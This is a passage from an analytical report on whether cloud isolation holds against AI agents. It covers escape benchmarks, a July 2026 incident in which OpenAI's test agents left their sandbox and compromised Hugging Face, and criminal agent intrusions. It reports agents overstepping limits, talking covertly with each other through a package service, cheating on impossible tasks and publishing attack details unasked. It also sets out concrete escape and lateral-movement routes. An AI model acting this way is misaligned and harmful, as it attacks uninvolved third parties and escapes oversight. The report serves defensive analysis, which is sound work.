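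With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The 193 kernel tasks come closest to a container escape, because the agent starts in a restricted process and has to take over the kernel, though it does not have to leave a virtual machine. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the kernel tasks, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. On kernel tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 12 to 3 and GPT-5.5's from 22 to 8. A real host would normally have such defences, so the lower figures are a better guide to the risk in practice. With the defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited about 4% of the kernel flaws within two hours.

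The 4% success rate has to be weighed against how quickly providers patch flaws. Modal's strictest deadline is 24 hours, and OVHcloud took 11 days to finish patching Januscape. An agent that succeeds can do so well within either period. The benchmark also gave each agent only one attempt, and in a longer test with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Many of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. If so, more time would not help with those, but the success rate on the exploitable flaws would be higher than 4%.

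The costs were also modest. Running GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task on average, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark and roughly $260 for each success with defences off. That last figure excludes the cost of finding the flaw, because the researchers supplied it, but an attacker exploiting a disclosed flaw would not have to pay that cost either.

Agents did not always use the flaw they were given. GPT-5.5 captured the secret 210 times, but Wang and colleagues did not count 90 of those captures because it had exploited a different flaw. Mythos Preview captured the secret through a different flaw 69 times. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful error nearby while studying the flaw it was given. If a provider repairs only the disclosed flaw, an agent may therefore still be able to use it as a good starting point for finding another.

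An attacker can also gain more by switching models than by retrying with the same one. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. Retrying with the same model does not raise *q*, as defined earlier, but using a second model may.

These results come from models running with their safety filters off, under programmes for approved security research. When the researchers turned OpenAI's normal filters back on and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack on any task. An ordinary customer therefore could not have obtained these exploits simply by asking, which gives providers some protection for as long as comparable models without filters are hard to get. The filters matter less when an AI developer is testing its own agent with them switched off.

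Wang and colleagues ran their experiments before Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 existed, so their totals are probably well below what agents can do at the end of 2026. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym, among other tests.

### Agents that leave without being told to

In nearly all of these tests, the agent was told to escape. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a well-known case in which the agent also did more than it was asked to do. A simulated user instructed an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model developed a multi-step attack that gave it broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of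 its attack on several obscure but public websites, apparently to show that it had succeeded.

CoSAI treats the episode as a model breaking out of its container, but Anthropic says the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment". By Anthropic's account, the sandbox was separate from the computers that held the model, and the model did not reach any of Anthropic's internal systems. The limit on egress failed, which is serious for outsiders whom the agent might attack. But the episode is weak evidence about escapes to a shared host, and it adds little to the case against assumption 1.

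The unrequested posts matter more for the second of the three roles, in which a customer's own agent exceeds its task. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested that role directly at Anthropic in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something outside that would help them finish it. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, including telling the agent what the sandbox is for and which rules apply and giving it a way to report a weakness, reduced the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%.

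These rates come from scenarios that the researchers designed to be tempting, so they are not estimates for ordinary use. They do undermine one reason for believing assumption 1, which is that most tenants do not want to escape. A customer's agent may try to escape to reach a missing file, even if the customer does not want it to. The customer, not the provider, also controls the measures that reduced this behaviour.

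### From test machines to production clouds

None of these tests attacked the hosts of a large public cloud. SandboxEscapeBench ran without monitoring and did not require the agent to be stealthy, and its paper warns against reading the results as the chance of breaking into a defended system. Monitoring would probably catch some attempts but might miss others, since neither Google nor AWS noticed Hertogh and colleagues' side-channel experiments over several months.

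Crashes look like the bigger obstacle. An agent that freezes a cloud host loses its own environment, gives the provider a reason to investigate, and has no engineer on hand to restart the machine. An attacker could avoid this by rehearsing elsewhere. KVM, QEMU and Firecracker are open source, so an agent can crash a copy repeatedly on a rented or private machine and attack the real host only once the exploit is reliable. Yibelo's work on PwnEscape took roughly this approach, using test machines configured to match Vercel's. Rehearsal is harder when the provider has modified the hypervisor and kept the code private, as AWS has.

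Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the broadest recent test without planted flaws, and its results are also the most encouraging for hardened systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser engine and an up-to-date phone. It solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite, the top category. Irregular, which did the work with OpenAI, says that these abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

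Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating means that the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in multiple well-protected systems without a person directing each step. "Well-protected" is evidently a weaker standard than "fully hardened". A patched microVM on a large cloud is probably closer to fully hardened, but Irregular's published examples do not include a hypervisor.

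Agents and people together are already finding flaws in that layer. Besides PwnEscape, Help Net Security describes a flaw that Tencent found with Corvus AI, its multi-agent system for finding kernel bugs. The flaw had been in Linux for about nine years, and in one setup it let a virtual machine write into the host's QEMU process. People took part in the research, so it doesn't show that an agent would have found the flaw alone. But a tenant trying to escape can also have a person and an agent work together.

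The scarcity of experts no longer supports assumption 1 for virtual machines. GPT-5.6-Cyber took about 12 hours to do what would otherwise have required rare skill. Part of the remaining scarcity is in access to such models, which AI developers control and cloud providers do not. For microVMs, the only evidence from agents working alone is one unsuccessful test on a developer's computer, though the agent did freeze the host.

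## The July 2026 intrusion across OpenAI, Modal and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked production systems that nobody had asked them to attack, whereas the controlled tests involved no attacks on real cloud hosts. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on its own research machines when some of the agents got onto the internet. They used a customer's application on Modal as a base to break into Hugging Face's production clusters.

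Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, after asking the security firm CrowdStrike and others to check its key findings. Modal issued a short statement. Each company has a reputation to protect, but the accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main events.

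OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages without permission. Those agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### The agents and their task

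The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work so that it could measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but an unreleased research model did most of it. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

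Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for ways to cheat, where a person would usually complain or give up. OpenAI found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join in. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the tasks.

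Training had encouraged this. When a tool was missing or broken, models sometimes finished the task by exploiting their environment, and they were rewarded for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as of security.

These conditions make the case a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent will attack somebody. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more computation than its customers can buy, so it is hard to estimate what a similar campaign would cost an outsider.

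The case is more informative about criminals, who would not instruct the agent to stay within bounds and would look for a model without filters.

### The package service and the first two alerts

OpenAI ran each agent in a container that was supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use JFrog's Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from public sites and keeps copies. Many containers shared one Artifactory service and one set of login details. Artifactory could reach the internet, so the agents' isolation depended on a large program outside the sandbox.

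Problems had started during training. On 8 May, an agent whose task needed files from the internet tried to make Artifactory fetch them. It failed, but discovered that it could leave files on the service. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anybody had a file that its task was missing. More agents found the notes and replied, using Artifactory as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory.

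The first of the three main alerts came a day later, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which services other machines offer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

That decision is fairly easy to understand, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and a port sweep during one may not look alarming. But the responders already knew that the agents had left the path OpenAI had planned, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. The agents kept their administrator rights for another week.

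The agents then generated so much activity that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service without the shared login. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

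This repaired one compromised server quickly and thoroughly, but the incident response leads did not yet understand that agents in separate tests were working together. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, which had been running for less than two days.

Agents also soon had a new message board. On 9 July, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine that their test sandbox ran on. OpenAI does not say which weakness they used. OpenAI's outbound network controls then blocked one of these agents from connecting directly to the internet, but the agent got around this block through Artifactory.

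*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which tries to recreate such incidents, advises builders of test sandboxes to keep shared services out of them, since a rule against using those services failed here. A cloud provider would find this advice hard to follow because its customers need packages, stored images and passwords, which they usually get from services that many tenants share. Any such service that a tenant's code can contact is in practice part of the isolation boundary, and it may contain far more code than the sandbox.

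### A customer's open application on Modal

OpenAI's test environments were short-lived, so the agents needed a more stable base. They found one on Modal, where a customer was running an application for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. The application compiled and ran code submitted by anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. By the evening of 9 July, agents had a lasting command line with full administrator rights inside the customer's container.

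Hugging Face and OpenAI give different start times for this. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Hugging Face timeline shows commands running in the container from 04:01 UTC that day. OpenAI's first recorded execution is at 08:30. Neither company seems to have a complete record.

Modal says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents' code ran in the customer's container, inside Modal's normal sandbox, and no other customer's work was affected. Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, blamed a vulnerability in the customer's code in a statement to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI also found no compromise of the platform, but it cites Modal's own confirmation.

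So the boundary between Modal's tenants held, but it is unclear how much this proves about its strength, because none of the companies describes an attempt to get out of the container. The agents already had what they needed there, a computer with an internet connection, and used it to forward requests, run tools and publish results for other agents to collect. An attacker with a foothold on a shared platform may have no reason to target other tenants.

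The base remained in use until 13 July. Modal's statement does not mention any detection of its own, and Hugging Face's responders recovered the agents' logs from the container while stopping the intrusion. Abuse of this particular application would have been hard to recognise because its purpose was to run strangers' attack code. The outbound traffic was probably more unusual, especially when the agents used a stolen key to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network.

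Modal recommends that customers protect anything they expose to the internet in four ways:

- require users to authenticate
- accept connections only from approved network addresses
- limit outbound traffic to what the program needs
- treat all code and input from users as untrusted

Modal adds that it never exposes a sandbox to unauthenticated traffic by default. Its advice is sensible and matches the division of responsibility in its other documents, but a customer who ignores it may not be the one harmed. The main victim here was Hugging Face, which controlled neither the customer's settings nor Modal's.

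### Thirteen hours at Hugging Face

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload datasets, which the company's servers process. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The agents could then upload files as those users.

Early on 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face worker, a container that processes datasets, return some of its own files, including credentials for the production systems. At 16:07 UTC, an agent used a separate flaw to run its own commands on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. Hugging Face has since closed both routes.

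The agents used credentials and the cluster's own management functions to get from a worker to its host. None of the accounts of the intrusion mentions a kernel flaw at this step. That evening, the agents obtained a credential with administrator rights over several internal clusters. According to noze's summary of the timeline, a set-up error had placed the credential's account in Kubernetes' most powerful group. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

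The worker's container therefore did not isolate the agents, and the control plane's permissions let them use one compromised host to compromise several clusters. The agents then breached the private network with a stolen key and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one repository and opened a draft request to merge code, but the change never reached a release.

Wiz's researchers had gotten into Hugging Face in a similar way in 2024, through an uploaded model. Hugging Face fixed the routes they reported, but two years later it had another service that processed untrusted uploads near powerful credentials.

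Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The table uses noze's figures from the timeline.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and building a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering and moving through Hugging Face's clusters |
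| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

This comes to about 2.7 actions a minute over four and a half days, and 5.3 a minute on 11 July. A skilled person might keep up that pace for an hour. If the work was spread evenly over 700 agents, each contributed about 25 of the recovered actions, so the pace came more from the number of agents than from the speed of each one. The true totals are higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

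Most of the agents' actions failed. In its timeline, quoted at length in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them. The agents tested many more paths than a person would, dropped those that failed and kept returning to earlier leads. On this account, the number of attempts let them find a route through ordinary mistakes, each of which a busy human attacker might have missed.

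The agents did less harm than their access allowed. The only customer content they read was five datasets apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. Its engineer Adrien Carreira said that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud provider was in a test mode that simulates the action without carrying it out (Fortune, 2026). A criminal's agents with the same rights could have deleted or encrypted a great deal.

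### How Hugging Face noticed and investigated

Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security signals, and says it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several of them. The detection was a success, but it came late. In noze's reading of the timeline, several security tools produced signals, but the system failed to raise their priority. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team.

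The agents moved through the clusters over a weekend. Their last recovered action came on the Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. They had been able to run commands on Hugging Face's workers for about 46 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend response was a weak point.

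The many failed attempts made detection harder because they hid the few that worked. SANS, a security training organisation, says each early probe fell below the level at which staff would normally escalate it. The agents also passed instructions and stolen data through ordinary public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself, so filters that block websites with a bad reputation would not have stopped this traffic.

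The investigators then had to interpret more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, which according to noze were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The agents had disguised much of their data, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding revealed. Investigators who relied on that search alone would have left many stolen credentials in use.

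The refusals did not let the agents in, and nobody has published how much they delayed the defenders. They did create an imbalance, since OpenAI had switched off its filters for the attacking agents while other companies' filters blocked the defenders' requests. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against such filters, but it advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

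### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, after reading about the intrusion, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

Two days later, its monitoring tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats these attacks as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, but they are the part of the case that most resembles a container escape on a cloud platform.

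| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents get from Artifactory's container to its host |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on Artifactory |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned hacking challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

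The agents reached the host through CVE-2026-53362, a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel. They identified the machine's kernel version, found a public exploit and adapted it. Control of the host let them move to other machines. Agents also gained administrator rights over the cluster that day.

The escape to the host came nearly four hours after the alert, and responders began to stop the tests another hour and a half later. OpenAI owned the machines and the agents, and no paying customer would have complained if it had stopped everything at once. A cloud provider would know less about the agent and have more reason to hesitate.

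In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 package stores that they had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left on another company's storage service, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned the two incidents were the same because Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It also required its research containers to run in microVMs and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model.

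Each time, OpenAI's tools raised an alert and responders investigated. On 27 June they let the agents continue, and on 5 July they repaired the server but allowed the tests to restart. They stopped the tests themselves only on 19 July. The main failure was therefore in how responders interpreted the alerts, although OpenAI's monitoring also failed to detect the agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was under way.

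OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, it is easier to design a detector for an attack that is already known. A cloud provider could not copy this defence, since it normally has no access to the reasoning of a tenant's agent.

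### Escapes, patches and stolen accounts

Assumption 1 is that a working escape is rare and costly. The case confirms on production systems what the tests had found for containers. Agents reached the host from a container at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, and two agents separately took over the virtual machine beneath their test sandbox. No company reported an agent getting out of a virtual machine to the physical computer under it, or from one tenant of a commercial cloud to another. The July events therefore provide very little evidence about how rare microVM escapes are.

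They do suggest that an attacker often won't need one. The agents reached the internet through a shared service, set up their base through an application that required no login, and took over several clusters with a credential that had too many rights. Stronger isolation between containers and hosts would have blocked some of their other steps, but not these three.

Assumption 2, that providers patch hosts before attackers can use a disclosed flaw, was false for the host that ran Artifactory. The host was still vulnerable when the flaw was public and an exploit was available. OpenAI calls the flaw recent but doesn't say how many days before the intrusion it was disclosed, so we can't tell whether a patching deadline like Modal's would have protected the host.

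The agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory that its maintainers did not know about, so faster patching would not have stopped them. OpenAI repaired one flaw at the start of July, and within two days agents found another way through the rebuilt service. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Repairing a single flaw does much less good when the attacker can quickly find another.

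The evidence is mixed on the first part of Assumption 4, that abuse looks different from ordinary use. Monitoring tools picked up the agents' unusual behaviour at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it looked much less unusual in the Modal application. The second part, that providers stop abuse before it does serious harm, failed badly. The agents had held administrator rights over Hugging Face's clusters for more than a day by the time the company cut them off.

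This case most undermines assumption 5, that an account costs its holder something and leads to a person who can be deterred. None of the companies reports that the agents paid for an account. They used 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, a storage account whose password had leaked in a public archive, and a stranger's application on Modal. Each of these led first to someone who had not taken part. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. Its evidence included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, but the companies made the connection only after OpenAI got in touch.

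The risk of a ban or prosecution falls on OpenAI rather than on the agents. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents. Schneier asked why nobody was charging the company under the main American law against hacking. This pressure may well make AI companies more careful about how they run such tests, but it came weeks after the agents had left Hugging Face's clusters.

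## Attacks by AI agents observed on notebooks and cloud accounts

OpenAI could eventually confirm that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face because it had their logs. Criminals don't publish such logs, so a security firm investigating a criminal attack usually sees only the commands and requests that reached the victim, and must infer from these whether a person, a prepared script or a language model chose each step. Since late 2025, several firms have described attacks on notebooks and cloud accounts in which they believe a model chose the steps. These cases are relevant to assumption 2, about how quickly providers patch, and assumption 4, about whether providers can recognise abuse and stop it in time.

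The most detailed accounts come from Sysdig, a company that sells cloud threat detection. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) explains how Sysdig distinguishes an agent from a person using AI tools. An agent reads each result and takes the next step without waiting for anyone, whereas a person prompting a model leaves gaps in the timeline while they think.

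### The marimo flaw

Marimo is open-source notebook software. The people in these cases ran it on their own machines, so they were responsible for installing updates and deciding whether to expose it to the internet. On 8 April 2026, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-39987, a missing login check that let anyone who could connect to a notebook run commands on it. Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw. Notebooks are attractive targets because they often hold cloud keys and database passwords.

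The first known attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026). Sysdig recorded it on vulnerable decoy notebooks filled with fake credentials. Sysdig set up the decoys only after the disclosure, so somebody may have attacked a real notebook sooner.

No exploit code was public at the time, and Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working attacks. Its own recording offers little support for that in this case. The attacker ran a short script to test the flaw, then typed commands, mistyping some and pausing for minutes at a time. Sysdig itself judged this exploration to be manual. AI might have helped to write the script, but the advisory named the unprotected part of the program, and the attacker only had to connect to it.

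CipherWatch's *Marimo AI Notebook RCE CVE-2026-39987 Exploited at Scale* (2026) reports that Sysdig counted 662 exploitation events between 11 and 14 April. *Root in One Request* (Raj, Kennedy and Staicu, 2026) estimates that only tens to hundreds of notebooks might still be exposed, so attackers were probably hitting the same machines repeatedly, including decoys. Sysdig says it first captured an intrusion driven by an AI agent on 10 May, so it attributed none of the 662 events to an agent. This suggests that agents were a small minority of the attackers exploiting this flaw.

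On Colab and similar services, the provider runs the notebook software, checks logins and installs updates, so it could repair a flaw like this one for everybody at once. The marimo cases are therefore weak evidence of how well those services would withstand an agent. Provider-run notebooks have their own flaws, such as the one Google repaired in Colab Enterprise. But Google's bulletin does not report an attack or show how often agents target such services.

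### From a notebook to a copied database

In the 10 May intrusion, the attacker entered an exposed marimo notebook and took two cloud keys from it. One key gave access to an AWS secrets store, which held a login key for another server. The attacker then copied an internal database from that server. Clark (2026) says in *AI agent at the wheel* that the attack took under an hour, but the published timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32, about 69 minutes. Clark does not say whether the target was a real organisation or a decoy.

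Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a model was choosing the commands:

- The attacker copied tables with names typical of a certain kind of AI application, although nothing on the server identified the application.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands put markers between results and limited the length of the output, which helps a program that has to read it.
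- The attacker took passwords and names from the output of one command and used them in later ones.

Each of these signs has another possible explanation. The attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so the table names could have come from the reply, though Clark doesn't report what the database returned. A person can leave a comment in a script. The April attacker, whom Sysdig considered human, also used marker lines. Clark concedes that scripts can pass values from one step to the next.

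An AI model most likely sent the commands in this stage, though this is less "clear-cut" than Clark says. Clark argues that no person could have typed them because they came from six internet addresses within 113 seconds. But the attacker used a relay service that changes addresses automatically, whoever is typing. A person pasting prepared text could also have sent eight blocks of commands in 113 seconds, which is one every 14 seconds. It would have been harder for that person to read a password in one result and use it correctly moments later, several times over.

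The timeline also shows a gap of 48 minutes between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a stolen key. By Morin's own test, this gap suggests a person, although Morin writes that there was no hesitation between steps. Perhaps someone looked over the stolen keys and then set an agent to work with them. Clark's claim is more careful because it covers only what happened after the first break-in.

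### Out of a container and into a cluster

*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes a second attack through the same flaw, on 29 May. The owner of this notebook's container had given it access to the host's container-management software, a well-known mistake that effectively gives the container control of the host. The attacker checked for several ways out of the container, including the kernel flaw Copy Fail, which was not available there. It then used the misconfiguration to take over the host and read its password file and login keys.

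The container also held a Kubernetes credential with broad rights, which the attacker used to read database passwords, AWS keys and an OpenAI key. The detailed account covers only one namespace, a subdivision of the cluster, although Clark says the attacker read the cluster's entire store of secrets.

The evidence that a model was involved is stronger in this case. An error message on the target contained a hidden instruction, and the attacker's software followed it and sent a request to the address it gave. The software also repeated a second instruction that a normal screen would not have displayed. A person would probably have missed both. A simple program that follows every address it finds might have reacted to the first, but it would not have used the results of one escape attempt to choose the next method, as this attacker did.

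The target was probably a decoy, or at least a system that Sysdig had prepared, because ordinary customers don't plant instructions in their error messages. Sysdig may have put the misconfiguration there too. If so, the attack shows that criminals' agents already look for such mistakes and can use them, but not how many real containers have them. It also adds little to the laboratory results, because the stronger models in Marchand and colleagues' tests escaped easily from containers with careless settings.

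### Eight minutes to administrator rights

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes Sysdig's earliest case, an attack on an organisation's AWS account on 28 November 2025. The attacker found working keys in storage that the organisation had left open to the public. The keys belonged to a user who could change the code of a program that ran with administrator rights. The attacker changed the code and had an administrator's key eight minutes after taking the first keys.

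The attacker then used 19 identities in the account, copied stored secrets and internal data, and ran the organisation's AI models 13 times. They also rented a GPU machine at $32.77 an hour but shut it down after five minutes. The attack ended after an hour and 51 minutes, when the attacker's access was cut off.

Brucato and Clark call this attack AI-assisted and don't claim that an agent ran it alone. The attacker's code had thorough comments, in Serbian, and unusually careful error handling for something written so fast. One script tried to download software from an Anthropic repository that does not exist. The attacker also tried account numbers from outside the organisation, two of which were runs of ascending or descending digits. One session was named "claude-session".

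The non-existent repository is good evidence that a model wrote that script, since models often invent plausible names, but a person could have copied the odd account numbers from sample code, where such placeholders are common. None of this shows whether a person or a model was making the decisions, because a person with prepared scripts could have followed the same documented route to administrator rights, perhaps just as quickly.

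### Cases from incident responders

Other evidence comes from firms that victims called in after an attack. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises a July report from the Israeli company Sygnia. A lone attacker got an AWS key through a weakness in an internet-facing application and took 72 hours to do what Sygnia thinks would have taken weeks without AI. The attacker simultaneously searched for passwords, created ways to get back in, copied databases and disabled some services. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* adds that the attacker succeeded in extorting the victim.

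The evidence for AI in this case is indirect. Elektrine's *Sygnia* cites the attacker's scripts, structured reports and highly parallel activity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* (2026) says only that the attacker "apparently" used AI, and notes that Sygnia did not identify a model. A small team with good scripts could have left similar traces, although Sygnia concluded that one person was responsible.

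*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' research and response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which the attacker said during negotiations that they had used leading AI models and agent software built for attacks. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, but the investigators also found files that agents had used to pass information to one another. The agents did in under ten hours what Unit 42 says would normally take people about two weeks. The attacker still set the goals and made the important decisions.

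Google's investigators found AI agents working from inside a victim's cloud. A criminal broke in and built an attack system there from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The system collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours, and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that they belonged to third parties. The account used for the attack belonged to a victim, as did the one behind the Modal application that OpenAI's agents used in July.

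The clearest evidence of an agent comes from a failed attack on the AI company Perplexity. The attacker spent two weeks in late October and early November trying to get the company's cloud credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that investigators found a server the attacker had left exposed, with more than 10,000 files from the campaign. Investigators no longer had to guess from the style of the commands whether an agent was involved, because the files showed that the attacker was running CAIRN, an open-source agent for penetration testing. The attacker had it looking for credentials that would give access to frontier models.

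### How far to trust the inference

Researchers are developing better ways to identify attacking agents than looking for odd comments. For *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues built decoy services that make an agent reveal something about itself before it gets a prize. For example, an agent might have to explain a change in writing to get a password, and models differ in how they write the explanation. The researchers identified which of 15 models was behind an attack with about 90% accuracy. They also identified which of four agent programs was running the model in 92% of cases, based on how long the agent waited for a slow reply and how it handled passwords. Telling the agents to hide their identity made the names they gave useless, but their writing still helped to identify them.

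Those tests measure how well a defender can tell one model from another once the attacker is known to be a model. In the published cases, defenders mostly have to work out first whether the attacker was a model at all. Nobody seems to have tested Sysdig's four signs on a mixed set of recordings from people, scripts and agents, so their error rate is unknown. Morin also expects that attackers may learn to fake the traces of AI.

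Decoys also bias the sample, because they will tend to record careless agents and miss those whose operators have prepared them well. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and in 19% when they did not.

The firms also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they gain from calling an attack autonomous, fast or the first of its kind. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google used that description for a case announced in November, but Sysdig had already described an agent carrying out a complete ransomware attack by July. The two firms presumably define automation differently. Still, criminals are very likely using agents, because Sysdig, Sygnia, Unit 42, Google and Perplexity all reported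 such attacks within about a year, some with the attackers' own files as evidence. It is much less certain how many criminals use them.

### Speed, skill or misconfiguration

The successful attacks have a good deal in common.

| Case | Way in | What let the attacker go further | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Keys in public storage | A user who could change a program with administrator rights | 8 minutes to administrator |
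| Sysdig, 10 May 2026 | Marimo notebook without the April fix | Keys kept on the notebook | About 69 minutes |
| Sysdig, 29 May 2026 | Marimo notebook without the April fix | Container with access to its host's management software | Not given |
| Sygnia, reported July 2026 | Weakness in an internet-facing application | Exposed passwords, loose permissions, poor monitoring | 72 hours |
| Unit 42, undated | Public interface to the company's software | Passwords in source code | Under 10 hours |

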